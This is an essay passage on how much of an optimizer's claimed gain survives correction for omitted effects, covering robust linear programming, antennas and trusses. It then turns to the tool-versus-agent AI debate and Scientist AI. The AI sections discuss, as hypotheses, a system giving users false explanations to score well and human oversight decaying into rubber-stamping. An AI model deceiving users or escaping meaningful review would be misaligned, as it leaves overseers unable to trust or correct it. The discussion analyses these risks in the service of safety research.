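The solar structures have two surviving shares because there are two reasonable baselines. Brenner and colleagues report that the first search found designs about four times as productive as a flat panel. The panel collects 1,012.3 mWh a day, so the claim amounts to about 4,049 mWh. The best design after the corrections collects 2,330.5 mWh, and the open cube, which people designed, collects 2,265.3. The surviving shares are:

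Against the flat panel: (2,330.5 − 1,012.3) / (4,049.2 − 1,012.3) = 43%

Against the open cube: (2,330.5 − 2,265.3) / (4,049.2 − 2,265.3) = 3.7%

Measuring against the cube instead of the flat panel reduces both gains by 1,253 mWh, which is 41% of the claimed gain and 95% of the corrected gain.

Neither share is precise, because "about four times" could mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5. That range puts the first share between 37% and 52% and the second between 2.8% and 5.1%. The panel area adds more uncertainty, because the best corrected design could use five times the area of the base, while the first search's limit is unknown. If that limit was three times the base area, the fair comparison is with the best corrected design under the same limit, which collects 2,011.8 mWh. The share against the flat panel then falls to 33%, and the corrected design collects less than the cube.

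The size of the gain also depends on the measure. The design with three times the base area collects 11% less energy than the cube but uses 40% less panel area, so each square metre of panel yields 48% more. For a buyer who pays by the panel, that is a much larger improvement than the 2.9% in the table.

The trusses are missing from the table because the researchers compared optimized trusses only with each other. They did measure how much a correction worsens the score, and this can be converted into a surviving share for any baseline. Suppose an optimizer promises to reduce some cost, such as weight or compliance, by a fraction g of the baseline. The correction then raises the cost of the optimized design by a fraction p. The surviving share is

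1 − p(1 − g)/g

| Claimed gain | Correction adds 1% | Correction adds 10% | Correction adds 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | none | none |
| 20% | 96% | 60% | none |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | over 99% | 98% | 90% |

("None" means that the corrected design is worse than the baseline.)

A 10% penalty from omitted effects hardly matters when the new design replaces a crude part, but it more than cancels a 5% improvement on a good one. Optimization is therefore most vulnerable to omitted effects in mature fields, where people have already found most of the improvements.

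The most useful baseline is whatever the engineer would otherwise use. An existing part also has an advantage that its score does not show, because years of service have tested it against requirements nobody wrote down.

### The price of protection in linear programs

The price of robustness is the performance an engineer gives up so that a design still works when the data are slightly wrong. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured it on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard collection of test problems. A linear program chooses amounts, such as how much of each product to make, to minimize a cost within set limits. The cost and the limited quantities are weighted sums of these amounts.

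Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated a coefficient as uncertain if it looked like a measurement, such as −8.598819. They left simple fractions and the coefficients of exact equations alone. After solving each program in the usual way, they randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 programs, the supposedly optimal solution broke at least one limit by more than half the limit's value.

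A program called PILOT4 shows how small errors can do so much damage. One of its limits requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal solution, one term contributes about 104,958 and seven others together contribute about −104,935, which leaves almost exactly the required amount. If the coefficients of those seven terms are all wrong by 0.1% in the unfavourable direction, the sum falls by 105, or about 450% of the required value. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, give this figure for errors of 0.01%, but the sizes of the terms imply 0.1%.)

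The correction replaces each requirement Σ aⱼxⱼ ≥ b with

Σ aⱼxⱼ − ε Σ |aⱼxⱼ| ≥ b

Here xⱼ are the amounts, aⱼ are their coefficients, and ε is the largest relative error to guard against. The second sum covers only the uncertain coefficients. It is large when big terms cancel, so the optimizer has to find a solution that depends less on cancellation.

Protection against errors of 0.1%, ten times the size of those that broke the 13 solutions, never worsened the objective by more than 1%. Protection against errors of 1% worsened it more, by up to 10% in some programs. The study covers errors in numbers that the model already contains, so it doesn't measure how much adding an effect that the model lacks would worsen the objective.

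The same approach was expensive for an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, where the optimizer sets the strength of each ring's signal. The antenna should respond almost equally to waves arriving within 13° of vertical and as little as possible to waves arriving from lower angles, up to 70° above the horizontal. The score is the largest unwanted response, on a scale where the wanted response is between 0.9 and 1. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas with random errors in the ring strengths:

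| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Corrected for random errors | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Corrected for the worst case | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

Errors of at most 0.1% can produce an unwanted response of 97 only if the absolute values of the rings' separate contributions add up to about 97,000 or more. The uncorrected design works only if these contributions cancel almost perfectly, and real components cannot achieve that.

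Without errors, the two corrected designs have an unwanted response 3.6 and 6.1 times as high as the uncorrected one. The correction with the smaller increase assumes that independent errors rarely all take their worst values at once. It is suitable only when engineers have good reason to think that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare.

How much performance is lost by protecting against errors also depends on the score. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski instead minimized the average distance from an ideal response pattern, protecting against 2% errors raised that distance by 79%, from 0.014 to 0.025.

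### Cheap and expensive corrections

PILOT4 and the antenna both relied on large quantities cancelling, but protection worsened PILOT4's result by at most 1% and more than tripled the antenna's unwanted response. How badly a design fails is therefore a poor guide to how much performance it loses when corrected. Likewise, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's six-joint truss and Kočvara's single bar both offered no resistance to some small pushes, but correction raised compliance by 0.9% in the first and 38% in the second.

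A correction gives up little of the gain when many designs score almost as well as the best one, because some of them are likely to meet the new requirement. Scores are often fairly flat near the optimum, where the loss grows roughly with the square of the change to the design, so halving the change cuts the loss to about a quarter.

More of the gain also tends to survive when the correction uses little of the limited resource. The diagonals added to the six-joint truss use 3.5% of the material. Even if they carried none of the stated load and the other bars became thinner in proportion, compliance would rise by only 1/0.965 − 1, or 3.6%.

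Correcting the model removes much of the gain when the gain came from the omitted effect itself, as with floating solar panels and one-point hinges. Every design without the exploit scores much lower, so a new search can't find one that scores nearly as well.

An engineer can get an early indication of how much of the gain will survive correction by using the optimizer to generate several very different designs that score within a few percent of the best, then checking them in the fuller model. If some pass, correction will remove little of the gain. If they all fail for the same reason, the gain probably depended on physics the simpler model omitted, although a handful of designs cannot prove it.

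### The cost of finding the gaps

The share of the gain that survives correction doesn't account for the cost of finding the errors. Take the hypothetical bracket whose corrected version saves 280 grams. If each kilogram saved is worth $1,000 over the life of the product, and the tests and engineers' time cost $140,000, the project breaks even after 500 brackets. A company that needs only 50 should keep the old bracket, even though 70% of the claimed gain survived.

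The effort needed for a check varies widely. One corrected truss search took only about four hours of computing, whereas each plastic robot took about 1.8 hours of human work, and most hardware is harder to assemble than plastic bricks.

This work multiplies when correcting one exploit leads the optimizer to another, as happened with the solar structures. Brenner and colleagues ran 200 candidates in each of the searches with limits of three and five times the base area. Repeating such a search is easy when a program scores the candidates, but it would be a major project if every candidate had to be built.

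The number of tests needed also depends on the engineer's goal. Ma and Zhao distinguish between choosing the best design on a fixed list and finding any design that exceeds a required standard when the supply of candidates is unlimited. In the second task, the engineer can discard a candidate after one failed test and try another. If a quarter of the candidates pass, finding one takes four tests on average.

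Certifying that a design is the best on a list is harder, because the engineer has to show that no other design on it is better. The surrogate may give a better design a low score, so testing only the top-scoring designs is not enough.

Measuring the gap before the search could prevent some wasted rounds. In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn classified ten combinations of gate library and circuit size by how much growth performance the low-fidelity simulator's choice would lose. He rated seven unsafe, meaning the worst loss exceeded 35% of the available range, and advised caution for the other three.

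But Flynn could do this only because he had reference scores for every design. He also tested four methods that adapt during a search and use a limited number of reference evaluations. Their estimates of the simulator's bias had no statistically detectable relation to the true regret. A short trial may therefore be enough to choose a decent design but not to show how much better another could be.

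If nobody thinks to check for a gap in the model, its effect stays unknown until it causes a failure. If 30 brackets survive a vibration test, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such brackets would fail it. But no number of vibration tests would show whether the brackets resist corrosion.

### Tools that report and agents that act

People have long debated whether AI that only answers questions could be both safe and valuable enough. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

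Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as both calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the calculation. He argued that a tool far more intelligent than people could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent, because it would have no goal that it could advance by deceiving the user. He accepted that it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. He also thought complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that a tool would allow safe experiments.

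In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler developed a related view, describing advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, rather than a single agent with lasting goals of its own. He did not mean that agents are harmless. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

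Truss optimizers fit Karnofsky's definition of a tool well, and the optimizer's curse shows that a tool can give misleading answers without having a motive. Wrong rankings are therefore a more systematic problem than his remark about misinterpreted questions suggests. But the engineering evidence supports his emphasis on feedback. Engineers could reject floating panels and unstable trusses before building anything, and new searches sometimes recovered most of the gain.

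In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued that "just show me a plan" hides several hard problems: the system has to work out what the user wants, predict what each plan would do, search a set of plans too large to examine in full, and explain its choice. People may be unable to verify the answer. A chess program's reason for a move may be a search through billions of sequences, and a biologist cannot confirm by reasoning alone that a protein will fold as predicted.

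Yudkowsky added that rewarding the system for an explanation people understand, or for an outcome people like, gives it something new to exploit. A system scored on outcomes might give a false explanation because a user who believes it will act in a way that scores well.

Engineering evidence is relevant to his point about verification. Nobody knew from the designs alone which robots would cross the real obstacles, but the team could build them and find out. Experiments can replace understanding when they are affordable and failure does little harm. They help much less when people can try a plan only once or when its damage appears decades later.

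The evidence is not relevant to persuasive explanations, because a truss optimizer's score does not depend on how the engineer reacts. It also does not show whether a far more capable system would remain a tool.

### Dangers the user never asks about

John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a tool that works as intended. Someone asks a future language model for a simple fusion generator to build in a garage. The generator works, and its owner publishes the plans, but the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. Nobody asked the model about that risk, although asking would have revealed it.

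Wentworth concludes that a tool is safe only if its user knows how to use it safely. This is a weak safeguard because powerful AI is most valuable for problems that are too complicated for people, and the dangers of those problems are also hard for people to foresee. Publishing the plans also cannot be undone. He therefore wants designers to build safety into the system, as some manufacturers do with table saws that stop the blade when it touches skin.

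In the discussion below the post, Wentworth compares relying on the user for safety to rolling dice at every use. If each use has an independent 1% chance of a disastrous oversight, the chance of at least one in 100 uses is 63%. Designers who build safety in roll only once. A commenter replies that people learn from accidents, so the risk per use can keep falling. If it starts at 1% and halves after every use, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Which estimate is more accurate depends on whether people survive the early accidents and learn from them.

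The same commenter objects that nothing is inherently safe, and that the usual case for tools makes only the narrower claim that a tool would not be working against its users. Another commenter sees the scenario as a problem of dangerous technology becoming widely available, which calls for controls on access to the model.

These engineering cases strongly support Wentworth's premise that people fail to ask important questions. The people who scored the solar structures left out gravity, and the rules of GE's contest set no vibration requirement. But these omissions affect whether a design does its intended job, so an ordinary test of the part could expose them. Wentworth's generator would pass such a test, because it works as intended and the danger comes from another use of the design. The share of a gain that survives correction therefore provides no evidence about how common or severe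 such dangers are.

The remedy may differ too. A truss optimizer contains no information about an omitted load, so asking a better question would not help until somebody adds the load to its model. Wentworth's language model already contains the relevant information, and its developers could train it to warn users without being asked. One commenter suggests the system should keep talking to the user until it is confident that the user understands the consequences.

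### The pull towards agents

Even if tools are safer, people may not be content with them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because people want results rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive.

Human review also limits speed. If review takes half the time spent on each decision, even an instantaneous AI can at most double the pace. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool, until their approval becomes a formality.

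Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop. It can also act as a tool by only giving answers, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, whether or not its engineers want that, and that companies also pursue agents because their customers want them. Truss optimizers and crystal databases don't test the claim about training.

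The robot experiments support Gwern's argument about intelligence, because agents that could run simulations solved far more tasks than language models that gave a single reply. But the agents acted mostly inside a simulator, and people decided which robots to build. In this case, much of the benefit of agency came without giving the AI control over anything outside the laboratory.

Removing human review saves little time when physical tests take up most of a project. Suppose a project spends 10 days on design, 80 on building and testing, and 10 on human review. Removing the review makes it only 11% faster, but removing the building and testing makes it five times as fast. The strongest commercial temptation in such a project would be to skip the tests, which are also the best protection against exploits. Having a person make the final decision would not help much if that person had only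 the optimizer's score to go on.

### Non-agentic AI for science

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories to explain data, and another would answer questions by calculating probabilities from those theories. Researchers could use it as a tool and turn its predictions into plans for experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

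To keep the system from becoming an agent, Bengio and colleagues would give it a training objective that does not depend on its effects on the real world. They would also ask it some questions about an imagined world in which it does not exist, so that it could not make a prediction come true by announcing it.

Results in engineering support the modest claim that non-agentic software can help scientists. Computed predictions led chemists to new compounds and a new superconductor, although many other predictions failed. These results do not show that a non-agentic system could match the best agents across science, or that its training would prevent hidden goals from emerging.

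The evidence is more directly relevant to their emphasis on uncertainty. An optimizer's single score doesn't indicate that the model may be wrong, but a system that reports probabilities could. However, those probabilities are only as reliable as the theories behind them, which may all omit the same thing, as the eight versions of Flynn's circuit simulator did.

Scientist AI is supposed to consider different theories, which could help. Suppose one theory of a bracket ignores buckling and gives it a 99% chance of holding, while another includes buckling and gives it 5%. A system that assigns the theories weights of 90% and 10% calculates

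0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 90%

It therefore reports a 10% risk of failure, where the theory without buckling would give 1%. The higher figure might be enough to prompt a test. If none of the theories includes buckling, the system can be confident and wrong, and more computing power will not correct it unless the system also generates the missing theory.
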